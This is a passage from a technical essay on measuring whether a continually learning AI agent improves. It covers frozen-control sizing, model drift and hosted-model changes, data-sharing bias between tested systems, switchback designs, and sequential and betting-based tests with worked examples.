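√[p(1 − p) / (N × f × (1 − f))]

With 10,000 tasks and a 50% success rate, the standard error of the difference in success rates between the new version and the frozen copy is 1.0 point if half the tasks go to the frozen copy and about 1.7 points if 10% do. The table also gives the smallest gain that a test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time, and the number of extra failures caused by giving tasks to the frozen copy if the new version is really 8 points better.

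| Share to control | Standard error | Detectable gain | Extra failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.0 points | 14.1 points | 8 |
| 10% | 1.7 points | 4.7 points | 80 |
| 20% | 1.3 points | 3.5 points | 160 |
| 50% | 1.0 point | 2.8 points | 400 |

If the frozen copy gets 10% of the tasks, the comparison needs about 27,800 tasks in total to be as precise as an even split of 10,000. Sending more tasks to the adapting agent helps little, because the smaller group limits the precision. With 1,000 tasks for the frozen copy, the standard error would still be 1.6 points even if the adapting agent had a million.

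The extra failures fall on the users in the control group, who get an older agent without choosing it. At the start of a test this may do them no harm, since nobody yet knows which version is better, and the control protects them from a bad update. Once the data clearly favour the new version, keeping the control exposes its users to extra failures so that the operator can continue measuring drift. An even split for a short test, followed by a small permanent control, limits those failures, provided that the analysis treats the two periods separately. A permanent control also needs security fixes, and each fix makes it slightly different from the original frozen copy.

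When several candidate versions share one control, the control should get more traffic than any single candidate. The FDA's guidance describes a ratio of √k to 1 between the control and each of k candidates. With three candidates, the control gets about 37% of the tasks and each candidate 21%. For 10,000 tasks, this lowers the standard error of each comparison only from 1.41 points under an equal split to 1.37. The larger benefit is that the control is less likely to score low by chance, which would make all three candidates look good at once.

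### Which copy to freeze

Comparing the agent with a frozen copy of the first released version shows how much all its learning since then helps today. Comparing it with the last accepted version shows whether the latest update helps, which the operator needs to know before adopting it. If the operator replaces the frozen copy on a schedule, say with last month's version, the comparison shows the rate of improvement over that period.

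When a frozen copy gets worse over time, an agent compared with it can seem to be improving even if its own performance isn't changing. In the hypothetical case below, changes in the world lower the score of any version that stops learning by two points a month, and the adapting agent learns just enough to keep its score constant.

| Month | Adapting agent | Original version | Last month's version |
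|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 58% | 58% |
| 6 | 60% | 48% | 58% |
| 12 | 60% | 36% | 58% |

The agent's lead over the original grows from 2 points to 24 while customers get the same service all year. The shop would be much worse off had it stopped the learning, but the learning maintained the service rather than improving it. A chart of the lead alone would look like rapid progress. Plotting the agent's and the control's scores next to the lead shows that the agent's score held steady while the control's fell.

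Comparing the agent with last month's version shows a steady lead of 2 points, which is easier to interpret but harder to measure. With 10,000 tasks a month and a 10% control, each monthly difference has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a single month can't establish a 2-point gain. Adding up twelve monthly differences to estimate the year's gain gives a standard error of about 5.8 points if their errors are independent, while a single comparison with the original version in month 12 has a standard error of about 1.7. An operator with enough resources may want to keep both a permanent copy of the original and a recent copy.

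Agents that operate computers do age in this way. Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*, tested unchanged agents after switching to a version of LibreOffice with a very different interface, moving from Linux to Windows, or lowering the screen resolution. Each change reduced success, in the worst case by 51% of its previous level. The researchers chose these changes deliberately, so the figures don't show how fast an agent would age in ordinary use.

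If a website renames a button that the frozen copy's code looks for, the copy may fail every task, and the adapting agent's lead jumps because of a fault that a programmer could quickly fix. The operator can avoid this by repairing both versions' tools in the same way and freezing only what the agent has learned. The comparison then measures the value of the learning, whereas comparison with an untouched copy would measure the combined value of learning and repairs.

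### Is the control really frozen?

Many agents run on a language model hosted by another company, which can change the system behind the interface. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes one case. From 5 August 2025, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers with the wrong configuration. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased this share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. An affected user's later requests were likely to go to the same wrong server, so some users had much worse service than others. Two more bugs appeared on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts, and the other could make the model skip its most likely next word.

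Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes, and the company wrote that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. An operator who compared an agent's July score with its score at the end of August could have wrongly blamed the drop on what the agent had learned in between. Running a frozen copy at the same time would have removed most of this error, because the faulty servers would have handled requests from both versions. Some error might have remained, since the routing bug affected requests with short contexts, and an agent with a year of stored notes may send longer requests than its frozen copy.

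A second episode shows that an agent can change while its model stays the same. In March and April 2026, users reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to the software around the model. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning and added an instruction to keep answers short, and a bug had repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning from some sessions. Weeks of testing before release had found no loss from the new instruction, but when engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time, one evaluation showed that this instruction had lowered performance by 3%. A frozen control therefore has to include the prompts, settings and surrounding code as well as the model.

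Pinning a model version helps keep a control constant, but it has limits. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights behind a model ID never change, but the company may update the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, which can slightly alter the model's behaviour. For some older models, a shorter name points to the latest version, so a control that uses the short name isn't pinned. Pinned versions also expire. For example, OpenAI will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, and it gives at least six months' notice for generally available models. A control meant to run for several years therefore needs a model whose weights the operator holds.

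When someone else hosts a model, a small test request sent regularly can reveal many unannounced changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 hosted models and asked for one token, which is a word or part of a word. They recorded the probabilities each model gave its most likely tokens. These fluctuate a little between identical requests, so they compared the averages of adjacent 24-hour periods and flagged only shifts far outside the usual range. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the models. That is 0.86 changes per model per year, or roughly a one-in-five chance that a given model changes during a three-month experiment if changes are spread evenly.

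The 37 suspected changes were spread very unevenly, with 2.2 a year at the hosting company Fireworks and none on 19 OpenAI models. None of the four companies that the researchers contacted confirmed a specific change, and at least one of the 37 was probably only a change in how the text was encoded. Running the probe hourly would cost about $0.14 a year per model at GPT-4.1's prices.

Only 23% of the models on one large marketplace returned these probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed the need for them in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* by searching for prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. The answer to such a prompt varies even at the setting that always picks the most likely token, and a tiny change in the model breaks the tie. The researchers monitored 53 hosted models for 23 days, and 8 changed persistently. One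 change matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one.

These probes show that something changed, but not whether the change affects refunds. To check that, an operator can run the frozen copy on a fixed set of realistic tasks, both regularly and after every alert. Because the copy and the tasks stay the same, a shift in the results beyond the usual noise points to the hosted model or the tools. The adapting agent must never learn from these tasks, or its own score on them will overstate its improvement. Anthropic's remedies after the 2025 incident included continuous evaluations on its production systems. After the 2026 incident, it promised gradual releases and a waiting period for changes that might reduce quality.

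### Learning switched on and off

In research, the simple equivalent of a frozen control is to run the same agent with its learning turned off. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, who work at a company that sells a memory system for agents, did this in *Learning on the Job* (2026). Their agent handled 97 customer-service tasks for a simulated bank, with another language model playing the customer. A task counted as a success if the bank's database ended in the correct state. They tested three versions of the agent, all of which could search about 700 policy documents. The first had no memory. The second wrote itself a rule after each conversation, told only whether it had succeeded. The third did the same but also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. Each version went through all the tasks four times, and the table gives the average success rates.

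| Model | Learning off | Told success or failure | Also given corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | not run | 39.7% |

The 95% interval for the gain from corrections ran from 5.7 to 15.7 points for Mistral Large and from 8.8 to 21.1 for Claude Sonnet 5. When Mistral received only the verdict, the interval for its gain ran from 0.8 to 7.2. These intervals account for variation from the choice of tasks but not for variation between learning runs, because Tablan and colleagues ran each version once.

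The round-by-round scores are the best evidence that memory caused the gain. In the first round, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 26 tasks with learning and 22 without. By the fourth, it solved 48 with learning, while the score without memory stayed about the same. The first-round scores matter because the learning agent also had extra tools and a reminder to search its memory, which might have helped by themselves.

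The first-round results also weaken the case that the agent had learned anything general. By the later tasks in that round, its memory held lessons from most of the others, yet it did about as well as the agent with no memory. The gains came when it repeated the same tasks, in some cases after receiving the correct actions for them. Tablan and colleagues argue that it had not just stored answers, because each conversation went differently and because one model's notes helped another. Mistral Large rose from 6.4% to 28.9% when it read the notes from Claude Sonnet 5. But that experiment used the same 97 tasks, so it shows that a second model can use the notes without testing whether they help with new problems. Improvement on repeated tasks may still be enough for a bank whose customers keep bringing the same problems.

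Xue and colleagues tested an agent that learns through further training instead of memory. The agent explored a program, practised on tasks that a language model generated for it, and updated its weights based on the assessments of an automatic judge, which agreed with human judges 93% of the time. They measured the result on separate benchmark tasks with fixed scoring rules. Across six programs, including a spreadsheet, an email client and an astronomy simulator, success rose by 3 to 29 percentage points. After changes in software version, platform and screen resolution, continued training raised success by up to 145%. This last figure is relative to the previous success rate, so a rise from 10% to 24.5% would be a 145% increase.

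## What goes wrong when an agent and its control share data?

A side-by-side comparison of two versions is fair only if neither affects the other. A frozen copy is unaffected as long as nothing the adapting agent learns can reach it. But companies often want to compare two systems that both keep learning, such as a current recommendation algorithm and its proposed replacement, and they usually train both on the same pool of logged results because more data makes better models. Each system then learns partly from what the other did, so the experiment no longer shows how either would perform alone. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error *symbiosis bias* in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*.

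Suppose the shop tests two learning refund agents, each on half of its customers. The cautious agent always uses the method that has worked best so far, while the exploring agent sometimes tries something else. The contamination builds up as follows:

1. The exploring agent tries a new method on a few customers and fails some of them.
2. The results go into the shared log.
3. At the next update, the cautious agent trains on the log and adopts the new method, without having failed any customers to find it.
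4. The cautious agent's score rises, although it would never have found the method while serving everyone by itself.

The shop wants to know the *total treatment effect*, the difference between giving every customer one agent and giving every customer the other. The experiment instead compares two agents that help each other by sharing data.

Brennan and colleagues describe the problem with a model in which user i's outcome is

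Yᵢ = β(zᵢ) + δ(zᵢ) × M + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × γ(zᵢ, zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the algorithm that serves user i, and β is its base performance. The middle term is the benefit of having M items to recommend. The sum is what the algorithm gains by learning from other users' data. In it, wᵢⱼ measures how relevant user j's data is to user i, and γ(zᵢ, zⱼ) is how much zᵢ gains from data generated by zⱼ.

The refund agents recommend no items, so the middle term drops out. Suppose the cautious agent has a base success rate of 50% and the exploring agent has 48%, because its trials lower its success rate by 2 points. Learning only from the exploring agent's data would add 10 points to either agent, and learning only from the cautious agent's data would add 4. If each served every customer, the cautious agent would reach 54% and the exploring agent would reach 58%. In an even split with shared data, both learn from the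 same mixture and gain 7 points, so the cautious agent reaches 57% and the exploring agent reaches 55%, which makes the exploring agent appear 2 points worse although it is the better agent.

Brennan and colleagues found some evidence of this leakage in a recommender system used by millions of people. Its operators randomly assigned whole countries either to the existing algorithm (the control) or to one that recommended recently published content more often. Among the control countries, engagement with recent content was higher where users' viewing habits were similar to those in the treated countries. Among the treated countries, similarity to other treated countries made almost no difference. This pattern would be expected if the system had learned from treated users' data which new content to show in the control countries. But it is only a correlation, and countries with similar viewing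 habits may also respond alike to other events. The analysis also doesn't show how much any leakage distorted the comparison.

Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, argue that such errors usually favour the version already in use. A candidate that serves a small share of users is trained and tested in an environment shaped by the existing version. At the gaming platform Roblox, where they work, tests of a new thumbnail format before launch found no significant effect in either of two release phases, but analyses after launch found an improvement. They give no figures, and a comparison of results before and after launch also includes the effects of anything else that changed.

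### The cost of separating the data

A *data-diverted* experiment trains each algorithm only on results from its own users. A *cluster-randomised* experiment assigns whole groups of similar users, such as countries, to one algorithm, so most of the data relevant to a user comes from that algorithm. A *user-and-item-diverted* experiment splits the items as well as the users, and each user sees only the items on one side of the split.

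The table applies the first two designs to the refund agents, assuming in the clustered case that 20% of what is useful for serving a customer comes from other clusters.

| Design | Cautious agent | Exploring agent | Measured lead of exploring agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent serves everyone (the truth) | 54% | 58% | +4 |
| Even split, shared data | 57% | 55% | −2 |
| Even split, separate data | 52% | 53% | +1 |
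| Clusters | 54.6% | 57.4% | +2.8 |

Keeping the agents' data separate identifies the better agent here but understates its lead, because each agent learns from half as many customers, which hurts the exploring agent more. Clustering comes closer to the truth but is less precise. If an experiment has N users in C clusters, the typical error can grow by a factor of about √(N/C), which is 10 for 10,000 users in 100 clusters. The factor is smaller if users within a cluster behave fairly independently.

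Brennan and colleagues also compared the designs in a simulation with 100 users and 1,000 items. They tested pairs of four algorithms, including one that was given every user's tastes and one that recommended at random. In the worst cases, sharing data made the rate at which users chose items look nearly ten times too high. All three designs reduced this bias. In the setting they examined most closely, diverting both users and items reduced it most and clustering least, but this ranking changed with how strongly users' tastes clustered. Diverting data could also create a new bias in the opposite direction, because having less data or fewer items worsens some algorithms' performance more than others'. Clustering did not create this new bias, but its estimates were less precise.

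Dividing the items between groups can itself change the results substantially. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Isolation*, measured this effect at Snap by running the same algorithm in every group. With 10% of viewers in each group, reducing the share of creators whose videos they could see from 70% to 10% lowered the viewing time of new, unfamiliar content by 12.3% and completed views by 19.0%. A group with 2% of creators and viewers lost 29.8% of viewing time. A smaller catalogue contains fewer excellent matches for each viewer. Their model implies that if a few matches are far better than the rest, the loss depends only on the fraction of the catalogue that remains, so a larger platform doesn't avoid it.

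### Sharing data selectively

An operator can weight the other system's data instead of discarding it. In *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, Si (2023) trains an additional model to estimate the probability G(x) that each logged record x came from the treatment group. If the treatment group has a share p of users, the record gets weight G(x)/p in the treatment system's training and (1 − G(x))/(1 − p) in the control's.

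For example, suppose the exploring refund agent offers store credit in 20% of cases and the cautious agent in 4%, and each handles half of the customers. Store-credit cases then make up 12% of the pool, and 20/24 of them (83%) come from the exploring agent. Each store-credit case gets a weight of 0.83/0.5 = 1.67 when training the exploring agent and 0.17/0.5 = 0.33 when training the cautious one. The weighted shares are 12% × 1.67 = 20% and 12% × 0.33 = 4%, so each agent trains on the mixture it would have generated alone. If the agents behave identically, every weight is 1 and both can use all the data.

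Si tested this on a simulated video platform with 1.28 million users. The two versions differed slightly in how much they valued videos that people finish. The table gives the average error in the estimated effect on the share of short videos, in percentage points, over 100 simulated experiments. The last column comes from experiments in which the two versions were identical, so every detected difference was false. The nominal false positive rate was 5%.

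| Training method | Error, 50% of users in treatment | Error, 20% of users in treatment | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared data | +1.8 | +1.7 | 4% |
| Separate data | −0.3 | −1.9 | 94% |
| Weighted data | +0.2 | +0.2 | 45% |
| No retraining | +1.1 | +1.3 | 6% |

With a 20% treatment group, separating the data produced an error about as large as sharing it, because the treatment system had too little data to learn from. Giving each system the same amount of data avoids that imbalance. An operator who can spare only 20% of users for an experiment could assign 10% to each system and exclude everyone else from the analysis.

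The false positive rates are a more serious problem. The standard test estimates its error from differences between individual users, which gave a typical error of 0.1 points for separate data. But in the experiments with an even split, the estimates varied by 1.5 points from one experiment to the next. All the users in a group share a single learner, so they are not independent, just as the tasks in one learning run are not. Running several independent learners in each group would measure the variation between learners. Shared data gave few false positives because both groups used the same trained models.

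Weighting also needs a good estimate of which system produced each record, and Brennan and colleagues expect this to be hard to get in practice. In Si's simulation, a small neural network estimated this well enough, even though it guessed the source of a record only slightly better than chance.

A simpler method is to filter the pool. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that bid in automatic auctions for advertising space. It keeps a record from the rival system only if the system in training would have ranked the same ad highly and would not have bid much less. In simulation, the paper compares each trained policy with one from a model that had served all the traffic itself. The KL divergence was 0.0066 with shared data, 0.0008 with separate data, and 0.0005 with a strict filter that kept 22% of the rival's records.

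Oh and colleagues then tested the filter on live traffic for one advertiser. For two days, a reference model served all the traffic and learned only from its own results. For the next two days, it split the traffic with the old model to create mixed data. Then the reference and four models trained in different ways on the mixed data were frozen, and each served 20% of the traffic for three days. The average cost per click, in local currency, was 19.6 for the reference, 9.7 with shared data, 10.7 with separate data, and 20.0 and 24.9 with two filters. But the 95% intervals for the reference (13.3 to 32.2) and the shared-data model (6.0 to 20.1) overlapped, so the live test is weak evidence for the filters.

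### When sharing reverses the result

An error in the size of an improvement may not matter if the experiment still identifies the better system. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) works out when experiments comparing bandit algorithms do so. At each step, two users arrive and each algorithm serves one of them, but both algorithms receive all the earlier results. The measure is *regret*, the reward lost by not always choosing the best action.

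Their main example is the *greedy* algorithm, which always chooses the action with the best average so far. Suppose there are two actions, with success rates of 80% and 20%, and the algorithm tries each once. There is a 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% chance that the better action fails and the worse one succeeds. The better action then has an average of zero, while the worse one's average always stays above zero, so the algorithm chooses the worse action forever. It then loses an average of 0.6 successes per user. Averaged over all runs, this case alone accounts for a loss of at least 0.04 × 0.6 = 0.024 successes per user, so the regret grows in proportion to the number of users.

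If the greedy algorithm shares data with one that explores, the exploring algorithm keeps trying the better action, and the successes raise that action's average in the shared data until the greedy algorithm switches to it. Li and colleagues proved that the greedy algorithm's expected regret then stays below a constant, however long the experiment runs. The greedy algorithm chooses a worse action only if that action's average is too high or the best action's average is too low. Every time it chooses an overrated action, it adds data that corrects the average. Let Δ be the gap between the best action's success rate and the next best. With n results for the best action, the chance that its average is too low by Δ/2 or more is at most exp(−nΔ²/2). The exploring algorithm supplies at least (4/Δ²) × log t results by step t with high probability, so this chance is about 1/t². The sum of 1/t² over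 all steps is finite, so the expected number of mistakes is also finite.

The exploring algorithm still loses reward when it explores, and its regret grows at least as fast as log T over T steps. The greedy algorithm therefore looks better in the experiment, although giving it to everyone would lead to far larger losses. Li and colleagues proved this reversal for two common exploring algorithms: *epsilon-greedy*, which sometimes picks an action at random, and *UCB*, which favours actions it has tried too few times to be sure about.

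Sharing data doesn't reverse the result when the worse algorithm explores too much. Li and colleagues proved this for pairs of epsilon-greedy or UCB algorithms with different amounts of exploration. The one that explores more than it needs to keeps assigning users to poor actions even after the other's data have shown them to be poor, so its regret grows at the same rate with shared data as alone.

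These theorems cover particular algorithms in an unchanging world where all users have the same tastes. In a system that learns separately for each user, data from other users would matter less. Li and colleagues conjecture that no experimental procedure identifies the better algorithm in every case.

They propose a warning sign for experiments that gradually give the apparent winner more traffic: the average result over all users falls as the winner's share grows. If the apparent winner is really better, that average should rise. If it falls, the apparent winner may have been relying on the other algorithm's exploration. In their simulation of the greedy and UCB algorithms, the greedy one had lower regret at every traffic split, so comparing the groups would never have revealed the problem. Overall regret rose sharply only when the greedy algorithm had about 96% of the traffic, so a company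 that stopped at an even split would have seen no warning. Because the check compares averages from different periods, drift could also hide a real warning or cause a false one. An operator could correct for drift with a frozen control that has no access to the shared data.

### Taking turns

A *switchback* experiment runs one version at a time across the whole system and switches between versions at randomly chosen moments, so the two can't compete for the same drivers or customers. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) describes their use at ride-hailing companies, where testing new prices on only some of a city's drivers would affect the others too.

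The drawback is *carry-over*, meaning that one version's actions affect results after the switch. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) gives an example with two ways to match drivers with passengers. A greedy rule sends the nearest driver, while a planned one keeps drivers where demand will be high. After a switch from the planned rule to the greedy one, the greedy rule does unusually well because the drivers are already well placed. After the opposite switch, the planned rule starts with badly placed drivers. The experiment therefore underestimates the benefit of planning.

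Bojinov and colleagues assume that the effect of an action disappears after a fixed number of periods, such as one or two hours for surge pricing, and give a procedure for estimating that number. Hu and Wager assume only that the effect fades exponentially. They show that halving the error of a standard switchback then takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times without carry-over. Discarding the results just after each switch brings this back down to close to four times. Long blocks between switches reduce carry-over but leave fewer random assignments. A two-week test that switches once a day may include thousands of tasks but has only 14 assignments. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) warns that the number of observations alone doesn't determine the power of such a test.

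Learning is an especially difficult form of carry-over because it may never fade. Hu and Wager's assumption rules out early effects that accumulate or persist, but an agent that writes down a useful lesson in one block still has it in the next. I infer from this that a switchback between a learning agent and its frozen copy works only if the operator restores each version's own memory and weights at every switch. Restoring an agent's memory would still not undo its effects on customers or drivers.

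### Agents with a written memory

When agents share a memory, each can use the other's notes as soon as it can read them, so learning can leak between them even faster than through shared training data. The experiments above tested recommendation algorithms, advertising models and simple bandits, so applying their results to agents with written memories is an inference.

If a frozen copy of an agent can search the agent's live memory, it is no longer a valid control, even if its weights, prompts and code never change. On the redesigned website, the refund agent scores 58% and its frozen copy 50%. If the copy could read the agent's notes about the new pages and scored 57%, the measured lead would shrink from 8 points to 1, and the shop might conclude that learning had barely helped. Such a gain is plausible because Mistral Large improved greatly in Tablan and colleagues' bank experiment when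 it read another model's notes. The control needs its own read-only copy of the memory, including any skill files and search index, from the day the operator froze the control.

Data can also leak from the control to the adapting agent. The control keeps using methods that the agent has abandoned, and the agent may learn from the control's results that one of them works again. An agent serving every customer would not have those results to learn from. Excluding the control's conversations from the agent's learning prevents this, but leaves the agent with less data.

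An agent that always follows the stored strategy that looks best resembles the greedy algorithm, and it can get stuck on a poor strategy. Ye and colleagues' web agent did this when it kept reusing its lucky guess about driving times. If it shared a memory with an agent that tried other methods, the other agent's notes might correct the mistake. The greedy agent could then win the test but get stuck again once it served all users alone.

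To compare two ways of learning, the operator can start both agents with the same memory and let each read and write only its own copy. Both should receive the same number of tasks, and each method should be run on several independent copies of the agent and its memory. Weighting adjusts how much each record counts in training, but it has no direct equivalent for memory because an operator can't adjust the influence of a single conversation on a note that already combines twenty of them.

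## How can results be checked continuously without raising false alarms?

Even when the agent's data are kept separate from its control's, an ordinary test has a 5% false positive rate only if the operator chooses the number of tasks beforehand and tests once. Because a new result arrives with every task, the operator may be tempted to test repeatedly and stop at the first significant result. This is called *peeking*, and it raises the false positive rate because each extra test is another chance to get a significant result by luck.

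Suppose that an agent and its frozen copy are equally good, and that the operator tests the difference at regular intervals. Each test has a 5% chance of finding a difference larger than 1.96 standard errors. With two looks, both give a false alarm in about 1.7% of experiments, because the second look includes the data from the first. At least one look therefore gives a false alarm in 5 + 5 − 1.7 = 8.3% of experiments. The same calculation for more looks gives these rates:

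| Equally spaced looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |

The new version appears better in half of these false alarms, so an operator who checks the results ten times has about a 10% chance of adopting an update that does nothing. As the number of checks grows, the chance of a false alarm approaches 100%, because the difference between two identical versions, measured in standard errors, eventually passes any fixed threshold.

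Peeking can also happen without scheduled looks. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an analyst who gets an inconclusive confidence interval and then collects more data. The final sample size depends on the earlier results, so the interval no longer has its stated coverage.

### Planning the looks in advance

Medical trials often use *group-sequential* tests, which fix the number of looks beforehand and raise the threshold so that the false positive rate over all of them is 5%. Pocock's rule uses the same threshold every time, while the O'Brien–Fleming rule is very strict at first and relaxes later. For five equally spaced looks, the thresholds in standard errors are:

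| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 2.04 |

A lead of 2.5 standard errors at the second look would end the trial under Pocock's rule but not under O'Brien–Fleming. The O'Brien–Fleming rule makes early stopping harder, but its final threshold is close to the usual 1.96. For 80% power, it therefore needs only about 3% more data than a single test if the trial runs to the end, while Pocock's rule needs about 23% more. For the benchmark comparison that took 1,950 shared tasks, the maximum would be about 2,000 tasks under O'Brien–Fleming and 2,400 under Pocock.

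A common extension, *alpha spending*, sets how much of the 5% the test may use up by each stage of the trial instead of fixing the dates of the looks. The operator can then move a look, as long as the results so far didn't prompt the change. But the operator must still decide the total amount of data beforehand, because adding another look after an inconclusive last one brings back the peeking problem. The method therefore suits a trial with a fixed budget better than an agent that will run indefinitely.

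### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, developed in the 1940s, lets researchers check the results after every observation. It compares two specific hypotheses by calculating how much more likely the data are under one than under the other.

In the benchmark example, let the null be that the new version wins 50% of the tasks on which the two versions disagree, and let the alternative be that it wins 60%, as it would with a true gain of 2 points and 10% disagreement. The ratio starts at 1. Each win for the new version multiplies it by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each loss multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The test stops when the ratio reaches one of two thresholds:

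- at (1 − β)/α or above, it accepts the alternative
- at β/(1 − α) or below, it accepts the null

Here α is the false positive rate and β is the chance of missing a gain of the stated size. With both at 5%, the thresholds are 19 and 1/19, or ±2.94 on a natural log scale.

The upper threshold limits false positives because every series of results that ends there is at least 19 times as likely under the alternative as under the null. The test ends there about 95% of the time under the alternative, so it can end there at most 95/19 = 5% of the time under the null.

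If either hypothesis is exactly true, the test takes about 130 disagreements on average, compared with about 265 for a single test with the same error rates. If the true rate is between them, at about 55%, the average rises to around 210, and an individual test can run much longer because there is no maximum. The operator has to fix the two hypotheses and the two error rates in advance, but not the amount of data.

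### Testing by betting

An operator who doesn't know how large the gain might be can think of the ratio as a gambler's wealth instead. The gambler starts with wealth 1. Before each disagreement, the gambler stakes a fraction λ of it on the new version. A win multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ and a loss multiplies it by 1 − λ. If the versions are equally good, wins and losses are equally likely, so the average multiplier is

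½(1 + λ) + ½(1 − λ) = 1

If the new version is worse, the average is below 1. Under the null, then, the gambler can't expect to make money.

Suppose the gambler plans to stop as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 when α is 5%. No stopping rule can turn a fair game into a profitable one, so the average wealth on stopping is at most 1. If the gambler reaches 20 with probability q, those cases alone contribute at least 20q to the average, so 20q ≤ 1 and q is at most 1/20. This result, *Ville's inequality*, holds over an unlimited number of checks. A test with this property is *anytime-valid*, and a wealth process like this one is an *e-process*.

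*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses the betting test to decide whether a language-model agent should keep a change to its own prompt, with λ = 0.5 and α = 0.05. The agent adopts the change if the wealth reaches 1/α = 20. Eight wins in a row bring it to 1.5⁸ = 25.6, which is enough, but seven bring it only to 17.1. Ten wins and two losses give 1.5¹⁰ × 0.5² = 14.4, which is also too low, although an ordinary one-sided test done once on the same twelve results would give a p-value of 0.019. The betting test is stricter because it allows the agent to stop at any time. The guarantee applies to one candidate at a time, so an agent that tests hundreds of changes can still adopt some bad ones.

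The stake has a large effect on power. If the new version's true win rate in disagreements is 60%, a gambler who stakes half of the wealth each time (λ = 0.5) loses money in the long run, because a loss halves the wealth and a win adds only half to it. The wealth then has at most a 49% chance of ever reaching 20, however many tasks the operator runs. At this stake, wealth grows in the long run only if the true win rate is above 63%. The stake that makes wealth grow fastest is λ = 2p − 1, where p is the true win rate. For p = 60% this is 0.2, which gives multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8, the same as in Wald's test.

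With that stake, the wealth takes about 150 disagreements on average to reach 20, and it gets there within 195 disagreements in about 75% of experiments. A single one-sided test after 195 disagreements would detect the gain 88% of the time.

If the operator can't guess the right stake, the gambler can change it as results come in, as long as the gambler sets each stake before seeing the next result. The gambler can also divide the starting wealth among several fixed stakes. If it is divided equally among four, the share on the best stake has to grow four times as much, which in the example takes about 70 more disagreements on average.

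In live traffic the two versions don't handle the same tasks, but an operator can still create pairs. The operator takes incoming tasks two at a time, tosses a coin to decide which version gets which, and ignores pairs in which both succeed or both fail. If the refund agent completes 58% of requests and its frozen copy 50%, the agent wins 58% of the remaining pairs. With the best stake, the wealth reaches 20 after about 930 requests on average. The fixed test needed about 1,200 requests, 600 per version, for an 80% chance of detecting the same lead.

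### Intervals that are valid at every look

The operator usually also wants to know how large the lead is. A *confidence sequence* gives an interval for it after every result. The operator places a separate bet against each possible value of the lead, and the interval keeps every value whose bet has not yet reached 1/α. With α = 0.05, the bet against the true value has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so there is at least a 95% chance that every interval contains the true value.

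An ordinary 95% interval is valid only at one sample size chosen in advance. When it is recomputed at many sample sizes, it will almost certainly miss the true value at some point. Waudby-Smith and colleagues note that a confidence sequence lets a company monitor a new policy during an experiment and deploy it as soon as the interval shows that it is better. Their method also works with data logged by another policy, even while that other policy is still learning.

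The cost is width. When the estimates are close to normally distributed, a standard construction that averages over many bets gives an interval of

estimate ± standard error × √[(1 + 1/u) × ln((1 + u)/α²)]

where u = 8.2 × n/n*, n is the number of tasks so far, and n* is the number at which the operator wants the interval to be narrowest relative to an ordinary one. With an even split of traffic, a 50% success rate and n* = 10,000, the intervals for the difference between two versions are:

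| Tasks so far | Ordinary interval, used once | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±6.2 points | ±12.1 points |
| 10,000 | ±2.0 points | ±3.0 points |
| 100,000 | ±0.6 points | ±1.0 point |

At its best point, the confidence sequence is 55% wider than the ordinary interval and needs about 2.4 times as much data to reach the same width. The operator has to choose n* in advance, but a poor choice widens the intervals without invalidating them.

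Waudby-Smith and colleagues give confidence sequences that assume only that rewards lie between 0 and 1, without a normal approximation. One narrows at the fastest rate theoretically possible. Another narrows slightly more slowly in theory but was much tighter in their simulations.

### When the lead itself changes

We have assumed so far that the new version's advantage is constant. An adapting agent's advantage usually changes over time, so the conclusion of a test depends on exactly which null hypothesis it rejects.

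The betting test's null hypothesis is that the new version was never more likely to win a disagreement than to lose it. Wealth of 20 is evidence that the new version was better at some point. If the stake stays the same throughout, it is also evidence that the new version's average advantage over all disagreements so far was positive. Neither conclusion implies that the new version is better now, because the wealth may have built up before the shop redesigned its website and the new version may have lost its advantage afterward.

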